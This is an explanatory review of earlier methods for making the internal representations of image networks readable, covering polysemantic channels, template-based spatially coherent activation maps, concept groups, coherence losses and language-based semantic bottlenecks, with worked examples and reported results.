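# Earlier approaches to inspectable deep representations: spatially coherent activation maps, bottleneck clustering and saliency maps

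## What there is to inspect inside a deep network

A deep neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. In an image network, the designer decides that the inputs are pixel values and the outputs are scores for labels such as "cat" or "road". Training determines how the network computes the numbers in between, by adjusting its weights until the scores fit the labels of the training images. These intermediate numbers make up the network's internal representation. Nobody assigns them a meaning, and a person who prints them out will usually learn little.

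The introduction to *Semantic Bottlenecks* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) mentions three of the ways researchers have tried to make that representation readable: training the network so that its internal maps have a coherent shape, condensing the representation into a few concepts or clusters, and highlighting the input pixels that mattered. Most of this work dates from 2016 to 2021 and concerns convolutional networks, then the usual design for images.

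### From an image to a stack of maps

A convolutional layer holds a number of filters, which are small blocks of weights. For an image of 8 by 8 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, a filter might cover 3 by 3 pixels and all 3 colours, which takes 27 weights. At every position in the image, the network multiplies the same 27 weights by the values beneath them, adds up the products and adds a constant. Most networks then replace a negative result with zero, a step called ReLU. With a border of zeros around the image, the filter produces 64 numbers, one per position. This 8 by 8 grid is the filter's activation map, which some papers call a feature map. A layer with four filters produces four such maps, and each is called a channel.

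The layer's whole output is therefore a block of 8 × 8 positions by 4 channels, or 256 numbers. One can divide it by channel into four maps, each showing where one filter detected its pattern, or by position into 64 lists of four values, each containing everything the layer passes on about that position.

The next layer takes this block as its input, so a 3 by 3 filter there has 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 weights and mixes all four channels. Real layers have many more channels. The street-scene network that Losch and colleagues modified has 1,024 in one of its middle stages. The grid also shrinks towards the end of a network. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) examined classifiers whose late layers had 14 × 14 or only 7 × 7 positions. Each position there covers a patch of the photograph large enough to hold a head or a wheel, so the map is coarse.

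### Why a single channel is hard to read

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that a single filter in a high layer of an ordinary network may be active at both a cat's head and its legs. The concept "head" also usually involves many channels. A representation is called distributed when one concept is spread over many channels and one channel takes part in many concepts.

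A made-up example shows why this prevents a person from interpreting the channels but doesn't harm the network. Suppose three channels take the following values at a position, depending on what the image shows there.

| At this position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's head | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cat's leg | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Car wheel | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A 4 in channel 1 could mean a head or a leg, a 4 in channel 2 a head or a wheel, and a 4 in channel 3 a leg or a wheel, so a person looking at a single channel cannot tell which is present. A filter in the next layer can pick out the head by adding channels 1 and 2 and subtracting channel 3, which gives 8 for a head and 0 for a leg or a wheel. Because later layers always work with weighted sums, nothing in ordinary training favors keeping a concept in one channel. A patient reader could work out the code by eye for three channels,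 but nobody could for a thousand.

Fong and Vedaldi measured how far real channels are from the convenient arrangement. They ran AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 images annotated for 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole objects. For concepts outlined in the images, they turned each channel's map into a yes-or-no mask by keeping only its highest 0.5 per cent of activations. They then compared the mask with the outline using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. If a concept occupies two pixels and the mask covers one of them plus one pixel outside, the IoU is 1/3.

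Fong and Vedaldi then trained a weighted sum of all the masks in a layer to do the same job, and found that one channel was seldom enough. The weighted sum did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7 per cent of the concepts in AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer, and for 91.6 per cent in the first. Average performance in the last layer peaked at 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For parts and materials the score fell again beyond the peak, which they attributed to unstable training, so these figures should not be read as counts of the channels that carry a concept.

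Concepts also shared channels. In the outlining task, about 15 per cent of first-layer channels were each the best available channel for 20 or more concepts. Some sharing was bound to occur because the layer had more than ten concepts for every channel. Fong and Vedaldi make the same argument about networks in general, since a visual scene holds far more concepts than a layer has channels. A person could still reasonably give some shared channels a single name, such as one they show that was active at the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. The best channel for a concept also scored an IoU of zero on many individual pictures, often because none of its activations reached the threshold. This complicates the study of channels through the images that activate them most strongly.

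Classifiers later than AlexNet have the same difficulty. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 is strongly active for both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Such a channel is now called "polysemantic". To distinguish it from a channel that responds to a feature two classes share, they compared which channels of the preceding layer drive it for each class. The patterns for clocks and cauliflowers had a cosine similarity of 0.47 (1 would mean the same pattern), just below the threshold of 0.5 under which they classed a channel as polysemantic.

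That difference also let them split the channel by concept. They made two copies, removed the incoming connections in each that mainly served the other concept, and added a third channel to correct for anything the copies counted twice, so that the network's output stayed the same. Across all the channels that met their criterion in that layer, the first copy's activation averaged 114 per cent of the original on images of its own class and −9 per cent on images of the other. The method handles two concepts at a time and needs class labels to find them.

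Researchers have not settled why trained networks mix concepts in this way. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, still classes this as a hypothesis for large language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that mixed units do not prove superposition, because rotating the feature directions would also produce mixed units, even in a layer with enough dimensions for every feature. The table above shows mixing without a shortage of dimensions, since it has three channels for three concepts. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

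### Inspectability, accuracy, faithfulness and trust

Inspectability is how well a person can tell what a part of a representation stands for by looking at its outputs. Channel 1660 is not very inspectable, but a channel that was active only on cauliflowers would be. Losch and colleagues proposed the Area Under inspectability Curve, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a layer's channels match annotated concepts. Inspectability is easy to confuse with three other properties.

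A network can become much easier to read and still predict about as accurately as before. Losch and colleagues replaced the 1,024 channels of a network's middle stage with a "semantic bottleneck", a layer of 70 channels trained on named parts and materials. The network's score for labelling the pixels of street scenes (IoU averaged over object classes) went from 77.6 to 77.4 per cent. Accuracy does not seem to require readable units either. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) report on experiments in which they penalised class selectivity, the tendency of a unit to respond very differently to different classes, during training. The networks needed little of it, and some performed better with less. Class selectivity is narrower than inspectability, so these experiments show only that good performance is no sign of readable channels, not that such channels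 are useless.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Leavitt and Morcos warn that a striking picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a model, whether or not it represents the model correctly. They cite a language model with a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was favourable. When other researchers removed the unit, the model detected sentiment almost as well as before. An explanation of a model can therefore be wrong even if it is based on a unit that is easy to interpret.

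The two properties can also conflict. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as combinations of a larger set of features, are now commonly used to separate mixed units, but they reproduce the original activations only approximately. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, compared such methods on vision models and found that those producing cleaner units usually made the altered network differ more from the original. Their own method extends the splitting of channels. Without using labels, it groups the images that most strongly activate a unit by the upstream units responsible, then divides the unit's incoming weights among several subunits whose activations add up exactly to the old value. By their measurements, it matches or beats the alternatives for clean units with no loss of faithfulness. They applied it to several models, including DINOv2,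 a large vision model in which single units still respond to unrelated things.

Finally, trust is the user's attitude to the network. Zhang and colleagues write that people usually cannot fully trust even an accurate network unless it can explain its decisions. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim, and Losch and colleagues cite randomised trials in which pictures of important pixels did not automatically raise people's trust. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asks whether trust means confidence that a model will perform well, a feeling of ease, or a willingness to hand over control. On the first meaning, a good test score would be enough and interpretation would add nothing. On the last, it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. His example is a system that forecasts crime for the police. One might trust its predictions and still not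 trust it to allow for racial bias in the data it learned from.

### Explaining afterwards or building to be read

Lipton also distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanation, a distinction that much of this literature uses. Transparency, in his usage, concerns how a model works, while post-hoc explanation concerns what else a user can learn from the model. Such an explanation can leave out the mechanism, as when a person gives reasons for a decision without knowing what went on in their brain. One of his examples of post-hoc explanation is the saliency map, an image that scores each input pixel for its importance to an output.

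He divides transparency further into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation, like a decision tree node that reads "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Inspectability comes closest to decomposability, applied to the channels of a layer. Cutting 1,024 channels to 70 also makes the network slightly easier to simulate, though no one could work through either version by hand.

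Losch and colleagues alter Lipton's distinction slightly. Their alternative to post-hoc explanation is to build a model whose representation lines up with concepts from the start. This shifts the question from kinds of understanding to when the work is done, which has become the familiar choice between explaining a trained network and building a readable one. Lipton grants that explaining a trained network preserves all its predictive power, but an explanation chosen because it satisfies people may be plausible and misleading. Building a readable network puts the meaning into the part that does the computing, at some risk to accuracy. Lipton says his division is not absolute, and the methods that split channels support this, since they start with a trained network and produce one with the same outputs and more readable parts.

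### A shape, a short list or a set of pixels

The earlier work that Losch and colleagues had in view offers a person three different things to look at.

One thing to inspect is the shape of an activation map. A map is spatially coherent if its activity lies in one connected region, as it would for a channel that detected a single head. The interpretable network of Zhang and colleagues trains its filters towards such maps. Another thing to inspect is a small set of components. If everything the network uses must pass through them, a person can go through them one by one and ask what each stands for.

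Both kinds of work repeatedly use softmax and entropy. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Entropy measures how evenly such shares are spread. It is the sum of each share multiplied by its logarithm, with the sign reversed. With logarithms to base 2, the three shares above have an entropy of about 1.2 bits, compared with 0 if one share were 1 and the others 0, and about 1.58 if all three were equal.

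The meaning of low entropy depends on whether it is measured across positions or across channels. Zhang and colleagues reduce entropy across the positions of one map, so that a filter is active in one place. In one version of their bottleneck, Losch and colleagues reduce it across the channels at one position, so that a single channel accounts for what is there. Neither guarantees the other. A channel may be active in one compact region of every image, but that region may be at a head in one image and a wheel in the next.

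Losch and colleagues call the short lists "clustering", a loose use of a word that usually means sorting data points into groups. Their supervised example, from *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (Bucher, Herbin and Jurie, 2018), passes the image through a stage that describes it entirely in natural language. Bucher and colleagues tested the method partly by asking whether users could detect its failures. The unsupervised methods include procedures that search a trained network for a sufficient set of concepts, and networks that compare parts of an image with learned prototypes. All of these methods produce a result small enough to go through item by item.

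The third object is the set of important pixels in the input. A saliency map may mark a cat's ears as the region that counted most towards the label "cat". It does not show what any channel represents, and Losch and colleagues object that such maps offer no direct insight into the inner workings of the network. They mention saliency maps as an example of how researchers had judged inspectability mostly by eye, without a number for comparing networks.

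## Spatial coherence of activation maps

To obtain spatially coherent maps, Zhang and colleagues changed the top convolutional layers of an image classifier so that each filter there would respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head. The method needs no part labels, only the category labels that a classifier needs anyway.

### One template for every position

Take the map that a filter produces after ReLU, a grid of n by n values, none of them negative. The part could be anywhere in the image, so the method keeps n² positive templates, one for each position where the map might peak. A template is another n by n grid, and it describes the ideal map for a part at that position. Each of its values depends on the distance d from the peak, counted in horizontal and vertical steps:

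value = τ × max(1 − βd/n, −1)

The constant τ sets the scale, and β sets how quickly the values fall. Zhang and colleagues used τ = 0.5/n² and β = 4. They added one negative template, with −τ at every position, for images without the part.

On a grid of 4 by 4, τ is 0.5/16 = 0.03125. The template is τ at its peak, 0 one step away and −τ everywhere beyond. With the peak in the second row and second column, it looks like this, in multiples of τ:

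| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Row 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Row 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A map's fit to a template is measured by multiplying the two grids position by position and summing the products. A map with an activation of 8 at the peak and zeros elsewhere scores 8 × 0.03125 = 0.25. A map with 5 at the peak and 3 at a distant unit has the same total activation but scores only (5 − 3) × 0.03125 = 0.0625. If the 3 were right next to the peak, it would add nothing to the score, which would be about 0.16. Against the negative template, all of these maps score −0.25, while a map of zeros scores 0, the highest score possible with that template.

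The method uses the templates twice. While the network processes an image, the layer finds the strongest unit in each map and takes the template centred on it as a mask. It multiplies the map by this mask and sets negative products to zero, so the next layer receives only activity near the peak. On the 4 by 4 grid, only the peak remains. When the peak is not near the edge of a 14 by 14 grid, the mask keeps the 25 units within three steps of it and removes the other 171. The layer applies a positive mask to every image, in training and in testing, even if the image shows a different animal. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, a follow-up paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), explains that the category is unknown at test time and that a filter's activation strength is not a reliable enough guide to it.

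### From templates to a loss

The other use of the templates is in training. Each filter gets a loss of its own, which training reduces alongside the ordinary classification loss. Zhang and colleagues first turn the fit into a probability. The probability of a map x given a template T is e raised to the power of their fit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the training maps. Their settings also give every template the same probability in advance, which is 1/17 in the example. The loss is minus the mutual information between the filter's maps and the templates:

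Loss = −Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)]

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is high if each map clearly belongs to one template and the maps do not all belong to the same one.

Strong activations help make a match clear. The exponentials hardly differ between a concentrated map with one activation of 8 (about 1.28) and a divided map with activations of 5 and 3 (about 1.06). With activations ten times as large, they are 12.2 and 1.9. If the divided map's second activation is in the bottom right corner and the normalising sum is the same for every template, the template at the peak receives 71 per cent of the probability for the larger concentrated map and 36 per cent for the larger divided one.

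Mutual information equals the entropy of the templates minus the entropy that remains once one has seen the map. This allows Zhang and colleagues to divide the loss into three terms:

Loss = −H(T) + H({T⁻, T⁺} | X) + Σ_x p(T⁺, x) H(T⁺ | X = x)

T⁻ is the negative template and T⁺ is the set of positive templates. The first term depends only on the probabilities assigned to the templates in advance, so it is constant (about 4.09 bits for 17 equally likely templates) and does not affect training.

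The next term is the inter-category entropy, the uncertainty about whether a map belongs to any positive template at all. It is low if the filter is clearly active on images of its own category and silent on the rest. The last term is the spatial entropy, which asks where the peak is, given that the map does belong to a positive template. A map that fits two positions equally well and no others has a spatial entropy of 1 bit, and a map that fits only one position has an entropy of 0. (The formula that both papers print for this term lacks its minus sign.)

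An exact gradient would involve every template for every map. The training procedure approximates it by using only the template that the map should match, which it determines from the category labels. It assigns each filter to the category whose images activate it most. On an image of that category, the target is the template centred on the map's strongest unit, and on any other image it is the negative template. If the map already fits its target better than it fits the templates on average, the loss pushes activity up near the peak and down far from it. On images of other categories, the loss pushes activity down everywhere.

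### Results on animal parts

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16. They started from versions trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, applied the method to the top convolutional layer, and added a new convolutional layer of the same kind above it. They left out residual networks, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. They note that this addition usually mixes the patterns of different filters in a single map, so the map would no longer show what one filter had learned.

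The experiments used 37 animal categories from three datasets with part annotations: 30 from an animal-part version of ImageNet's detection data, six from Pascal VOC Part, and one, birds, from CUB200-2011, which has about 11,800 pictures of 200 species. The networks learned either to distinguish images of one category from images of others or to sort images into several categories. Only the evaluation used the part annotations.

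One evaluation measure, part interpretability, follows Network Dissection, a method for matching channels with annotated concepts. The measure compares a filter's strongest activations with the outline of each part, using the same 0.5 per cent cut-off as Fong and Vedaldi. If the intersection over union (IoU) exceeds 0.2, the filter matches that part in that image. The filter's score is the share of images containing its best part in which it matches that part. A layer average of 0.77 means that filters match their best part in an average of 77 per cent of the images that contain it.

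The other measure, location instability, doesn't require outlines. If a filter always responds to the shoulder, the distance from its strongest unit to the animal's head should stay about the same across images. The measure divides this distance by the image's diagonal and computes the standard deviation over the 100 images with the strongest response. It then averages the result over several landmarks and all filters, and lower values are better.

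The table gives results on Pascal VOC Part for networks that identify a single category, first for the ordinary network and then for the interpretable one.

| Network | Part interpretability | Location instability | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.40 → 93.93 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.82 → 94.17 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.74 → 95.47 |
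| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.66 → 95.39 |

Part interpretability improved for 23 of the 24 combinations of network and animal, all except VGG-S on sheep. Location instability also fell on the other two datasets, most of all on birds, from 0.137–0.150 to 0.065–0.076. The filters were still far from exact. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the fall for VGG-16 in the table would reduce the typical fluctuation from about 44 pixels to about 30.

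The effect on accuracy depended on the task. When the interpretable networks had to pick out a single category, they lost between 0.24 points (AlexNet on birds) and 3.27 points (VGG-16 on Pascal VOC Part). In the second case, the error rate more than tripled, from 1.34 to 4.61 per cent. With several categories, the interpretable networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones. On the six Pascal animals, with a softmax output, accuracy rose from 78.15 to 86.13 per cent for VGG-S and from 89.71 to 91.60 per cent for VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues suggest that filters with a clear meaning early in training made later learning easier. The additional layer may also have helped, since the ordinary networks in this comparison did not have one.

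### The mask and the loss

The follow-up paper tests the same four networks, again without residual ones, and adds a control with an ordinary extra layer, which makes it easier to judge what caused the gains. For VGG-16 on the bird dataset, this layer alone reduced location instability from 0.137 to 0.097, and the interpretable network reached 0.076. The extra layer alone therefore gave about two thirds of the original improvement, compared with about one third on Pascal VOC Part.

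Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with the mask but without the loss. In the top layer, the loss made almost no difference to location instability on Pascal VOC Part (lower is better). AlexNet scored 0.089 without the loss and 0.088 with it, and VGG-16 scored 0.094 without it and 0.096 with it. The mask probably keeps locations stable without the loss because it passes on only one region per filter throughout training, so a filter is useful to later layers only if its peak is in an informative place. The mask may also raise part interpretability more directly, because Zhang and colleagues computed that score from masked maps, and removing distant activity makes it easier for the remaining area to overlap with a single part.

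The loss also improved semantic purity, the share of a filter's activation before masking that falls in the area the mask would keep. On Pascal VOC Part, purity rose from 0.370 to 0.566 in VGG-16 and from 0.217 to 0.406 in VGG-S. The loss also reduced location instability in the lower of VGG-16's two interpretable layers, from 0.134 to 0.126, and from 0.136 to 0.118 on the 30 ImageNet animals.

The loss had its largest effect on how well filters separated categories. In a VGG-16 trained to tell the six animals apart by separate yes-or-no decisions, the average peak activation was 948.9 on a filter's own category and 81.5 on the others. Without the loss, the averages were 40.5 and 12.9, so the ratio rose from about 3 to about 12. The activations were also much larger with the loss, which is consistent with its favouring strong responses. The gain in separation was smaller in some other networks,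 such as VGG-S, where the ratio on the same task rose only from 2.3 to 3.1.

Individual filters also became more informative. Zhang and colleagues classified images as birds or random pictures by whether one filter's highest activation exceeded a threshold. Averaged over the filters of VGG-16, accuracy rose from 72.1 to 82.4 per cent. However, the interpretable networks were slightly easier to fool with adversarial attacks, which alter an image's pixels to cause a wrong answer. The average distortion needed fell from 0.00302 to 0.00243 for VGG-M and by less for the two other networks tested. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of texture information.

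They also named the filters by hand. In the cat network, 55.8 per cent of the filters responded to the eyes and 32.7 per cent to the nose and mouth. In the horse network, 75 per cent responded to the torso. Anyone inspecting these layers would find many filters with the same name and still have to work out whether they differ usefully. Neither the loss nor the mask discourages such duplicates, because each treats every filter separately.

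The follow-up paper discusses the limits of both measures. Part interpretability depends on named parts, but a filter may well respond to a region without a name, such as the head and neck together. Location instability works for such regions, but it assumes that the distance between two parts of an animal stays fairly constant, which is not true of a snake. The training examples were also crops around a single animal, so heads and torsos tended to be in similar places. A dummy filter that always peaked at the centre of the crop would be a useful baseline for location instability.

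### Compactness and meaning

A filter can produce compact maps and still mark different things in different images, because the loss does not compare what the active regions look like. The spatial entropy concerns one image at a time, and the inter-category entropy depends only on whether the filter responds. A filter that alternated between a cat's head and its tail could therefore do as well on both terms as one that always peaked at the head. Any consistency must come from something other than the loss. A filter applies the same weights at every position, which limits how different the patterns it responds to can be, and the classification task favours parts that distinguish the category. The follow-up paper claims that the loss itself ensures a consistent part across images, but the formula does not guarantee this. The location measurements support consistency as an average tendency in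 these networks.

Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, provide an example of coherence without meaning. They add a rule modelled on Conway's Game of Life to each layer of a network. In the Game of Life, the cells of a grid switch on or off depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. The added rule, which training cannot change, adjusts each unit's output based on the unit's neighbourhood in the layer's input.

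Cohen and Gilmore's main test network classifies handwritten digits with ten fully connected hidden layers, each with one unit per pixel. An activation map in this network shows a whole layer, not a single channel. Its smoothness is the share of its variation that consists of broad rather than fine patterns, so speckle scores close to 0. Their preferred rule raised the smoothness of the last hidden layer from 0.09 to 0.96.

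In a comparison of ten rules, one called "Day & Night" produced maps about as smooth as those of the preferred rule (0.95 against 0.94) and similarly compressible. But Cohen and Gilmore saw from the maps that Day & Night let the active region grow until it filled most of the grid and the shape of the digit disappeared. The deep layers of Day & Night networks also agreed closely across random initializations before any training, with a correlation of 0.91, so most of that regularity came from the rule rather than from learning.

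This manuscript covers small networks, largely on handwritten digits, and lists no research institution, so it would be weak support for a general claim about what such rules achieve. But one counterexample is enough to show that a coherence score can be near its maximum when the map has lost the shape a person would want to see. Even maps that resemble the digit can mislead. The fully connected network with the preferred rule did not rely mainly on the digit, since noise over the background reduced accuracy to 79.8 per cent, while noise over the same number of digit pixels reduced it only to 85.3 per cent.

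A channel can also be meaningful without having a compact activation map. Network Dissection sorts concepts into objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours, and Zhang and colleagues regard only objects and parts as having specific shapes. A channel that detected grass would be easy to name, but its map would cover all the grass in the image, perhaps on both sides of a road, and the mask would remove most of it. Zhang and colleagues accept this restriction. They planned separate filters for textures, and the follow-up paper lists textures among the things the method does not suit.

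Zhang and colleagues defend the single peak by assuming that a shape repeated across an image is more likely to be a low-level texture, such as an edge or a colour, than a high-level part. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for photographs of one animal, which has one head and a lot of fur. It fails for the windows of a building, the wheels of a car and the faces in a crowd. For paired parts, they reply that the left and right eyes can each have a filter, because the areas around them are mirror images and therefore differ. That might work for eyes, though it doubles the number of channels a person has to inspect, and it is less convincing for the legs of a horse.

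Their own evaluation, however, merges a bird's left and right legs and feet into one part called "leg", and a cat's front legs into another. The experiments could not have exposed the problem in crowded scenes, because the method assumes one object per image. Street scenes like those Losch and colleagues used constantly break this assumption. A channel allowed only one peak could mark just one car in a row of parked cars, which is of little use when the network has to label every pixel.

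Two further restrictions limit the method to small classification tasks. It assumes that categories do not share parts, so a dog's eyes and a cat's eyes need different filters. Each filter also belongs to only one category, so a layer may have too few filters for a large number of categories. A layer of 512 filters has about 85 for each of six animals, but only about one for every two categories when there are 1,000. According to the follow-up paper, accuracy would then suffer or the layer would have to grow.

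### Closeness between channels, units and samples

Researchers have also trained or wired networks so that things other than the active positions in a map lie close together. They use similar terms for these properties, which differ from the spatial coherence of activation maps.

| Property | What lies close together |
|---|---|
| Spatial coherence of a map | The positions where one channel is active in one image |
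| Concept group | The regions where several channels are active in one image |
| Topographic order | Units with similar responses, within the layout of a layer |
| Coherence of samples and features | The samples that activate one feature, and the features that one sample activates |

Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, divide the filters of each layer into equal-sized groups before training. They then train the filters in each group to be active in the same regions, hoping that several filters will capture a concept more reliably than one. The method uses only the task's own labels.

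The procedure passes each map through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1, and treats the results as the probabilities that the filter is active at each position. For two such maps, a and b, the group activation loss is based on the distance

D(a, b) = 2‖a − b‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖ + ‖a − b‖)

where ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute values. For yes-or-no masks this is exactly 1 minus the IoU. Two masks of two pixels each that share one pixel differ at two positions, so D = 4/6 = 2/3, and their IoU is 1/3. Two filters that are scattered over the image in the same way would have a distance of 0, so this loss does not make any single map compact.

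Varshneya and colleagues add a spatial loss, which is the average distance of a filter's activity from its own centre. Unlike the templates, this loss penalizes activity away from the peak but still permits it. The layer also has no mask, and they argue that the hard mask of the interpretable CNN can restrict what a network can represent. Oddly, the spatial loss is higher for one large connected object than for a small one. They also replace the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on the total size of each group's weights, which encourages the network to rely on a few groups.

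Varshneya and colleagues counted how many different annotated concepts the channels of each layer matched and added up the counts over the layers. For AlexNet trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, the total rose from 130 to 185. Most of this gain came from the penalty on group weights, which does not concern the position of activity and raised the total to 173 by itself. For AlexNet trained on ImageNet the total rose only from 136 to 141, and for VGG-16 from 259 to 266. They state that accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent in each case, but their table shows a loss of about 1.2 points for both networks on ImageNet. These results give modest support to the idea of groups that fire together.

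The order of channels in a convolutional layer is normally arbitrary, because swapping two channels and the matching weights in the next layer leaves the output unchanged. A topographic layer arranges its units so that those that respond alike are neighbours. This could help a person navigate the layer, but each unit might still respond to a mixture of things.

Cohen and Gilmore's fully connected network developed this kind of spatial order. Between 68 and 70 per cent of the hidden-unit pairs whose activity correlated above 0.5 were within two pixels of each other, compared with 2 per cent in the plain network. Replacing the Game of Life rule with a simple blur of the layer's input produced the same geometry, so the order came from local regulation in general.

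With Cohen and Gilmore's preferred rule, the order also made networks from different random starting points comparable unit by unit. When they averaged the weights of five such networks, the result still classified 88.8 per cent of the test digits correctly, while the average of five plain networks was at chance. If a person named a unit in one of these networks, the name might also fit the same unit in another. This advantage is uncommon, and the compactness of individual maps does not provide it.

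*Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general notion of coherence, one that doesn't depend on an image grid. It arranges a layer's activations as a table with one row per sample and one column per feature (a unit of the layer). Each feature should be active on similar samples, and each sample should activate similar features, where two samples or features are similar if the distance between their rows or columns is short. The paper contrasts this with sparsity, which limits how many samples a feature is active on but not which ones. A channel that detects grass could be coherent in this sense even if its activation map were scattered.

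The definition has two parts. Locality requires the features active on a sample to lie close to their weighted average, with weights proportional to the squared activations. For a sample r with weights w_j on the features c_j, whose weighted average is φ(r), the variance is

Var(r) = Σ_j w_j ‖φ(r) − c_j‖²

If a sample activates two features at strengths 3 and 1, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. When the features are 2 units apart, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2² = 0.36, and when they are 1 unit apart, it is 0.09. For the covering condition, each feature is replaced by the average of the samples it is active on. The features active on a sample should then be near that sample. Both conditions also apply with samples and features swapped. The training loss adds up the worst violations above a threshold, which was 0.1 in the image experiments.

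Gaukstad and colleagues prove that the samples and the features form point clouds with the same overall shape, up to differences on a scale of √ε, if no variance or covering value exceeds ε and the averaging does not stretch distances. They measure distance relative to the average distance between points. They reached values of around 0.15, which give a scale of about 0.39, so the guarantee covers only the coarse shape.

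They tested the loss on autoencoders, which compress an input into a small layer and then reconstruct it. Images of a handwritten 6 rotated to 72 angles form a circle, and an easily readable feature would be active on one arc. Averaged over five runs, 100 per cent of the features trained with the loss met the criterion for tuning to an angle, compared with 63.3 per cent with a standard sparsity penalty and 43.8 per cent with neither. The reconstruction error stayed about the same.

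Gaukstad and colleagues applied the coherence loss to the table of word representations in a small language model with a vocabulary of 2,000 words. They gave the ten words that most strongly activated each feature to another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, and asked whether the words shared a category. On average it accepted 87.6 of 256 features, and it accepted none from an otherwise identical model trained without the loss. The loss slightly reduced accuracy at predicting hidden words, from 53.3 to 52.4 per cent. They advise caution about the exact counts. The accepted features were also repetitive, and in the one run they list in full, 19 of the 81 stood for numbers or years.

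These experiments did not include image classifiers. Gaukstad and colleagues expect less benefit for those models, because training on class labels removes much of the variation within a class and leaves little shape to preserve. They also found an unintended way for the model to lower the loss. The loss measures distances relative to the average, so the model could reduce it by splitting the vocabulary into two clusters and pushing them apart. To prevent this, they computed part of the loss on small neighbourhoods of similar words.

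Their experiment with two digits, 3 and 7, shows that this kind of coherence does not determine what the features mean either. The coherence scores hardly varied over ten runs, but in some runs the digits formed separate circles, and in others they merged into one circle, where the features showed an image's angle but not its digit. On average, 44.5 per cent of the features had more than three quarters of their activation on one digit, with a standard deviation of 36 points between runs. Adding a sparsity penalty raised this share to 91.9 per cent and made the digits reliably form separate circles, but it also raised the reconstruction error from 0.009 to 0.014.

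## Bottlenecks made of named concepts

A person can choose what each channel means in advance. This is more direct than making activation maps compact or layers orderly, neither of which determines what a channel means. The person lists concepts, trains one component of the network to predict each concept, and passes only the outputs of these components to the later layers. Researchers call this stage a bottleneck, a word that can mean three things.

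A bottleneck can have few dimensions, like the 70 channels that Losch and colleagues put in place of 1,024. It can also have components that a person can name, or limit information so that later layers lose whatever the names do not cover. A stage can have one of these properties without the others. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues built a layer for ImageNet with 4,505 components, all of them named, but this was more than twice the 2,048 features that fed it. A single number has only one dimension, but with enough decimal places it could encode an entire image.

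### A caption and ten questions

Bucher and colleagues named the contents of an image by describing them in sentences. Their system works in five steps:

1. A captioning model writes a sentence about the image.
2. A question generator, which starts from the caption and from features of the image, writes a question.
3. A question-answering model answers it from the image.
4. The generator uses this exchange to write the next question, until there are ten.
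5. An encoder turns the caption, questions and answers into a list of numbers, typically 512, which a classifier or an image search uses in place of the image.

This is translation into language, not clustering in the usual sense. The limit comes from how much information the text can hold, not from a reduction in the number of dimensions, since the system also represents an image by 512 numbers before translating it.

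Bucher and colleagues used photographs from MS-COCO labelled for 80 kinds of object, each with a caption and ten questions and answers written by people. They measured classification by mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the classifier ranks images that contain an object above images that don't.

| What the classifier receives | mAP (%) |
|---|---|
| Image features | 61.1 |
| Caption only | 51.6 |
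| Questions and answers only | 49.9 |
| Caption, questions and answers | 56.0 |
| All of the text and the image features | 64.2 |

The text therefore lowered the score by about 5 points. With human captions and answers, the score rose to 72.2, so errors by the 2018 captioning and answering models mattered more than the use of language.

Bucher and colleagues report a 10 per cent gain over image features in image search but don't show how they calculated it. The figure fits the rise in their overall search score from 72.7 to 79.9, a relative increase of about 10 per cent. Elsewhere they put the improvement at 4.8 per cent. The test also favours text, because it counts two images as similar if people described them in similar words.

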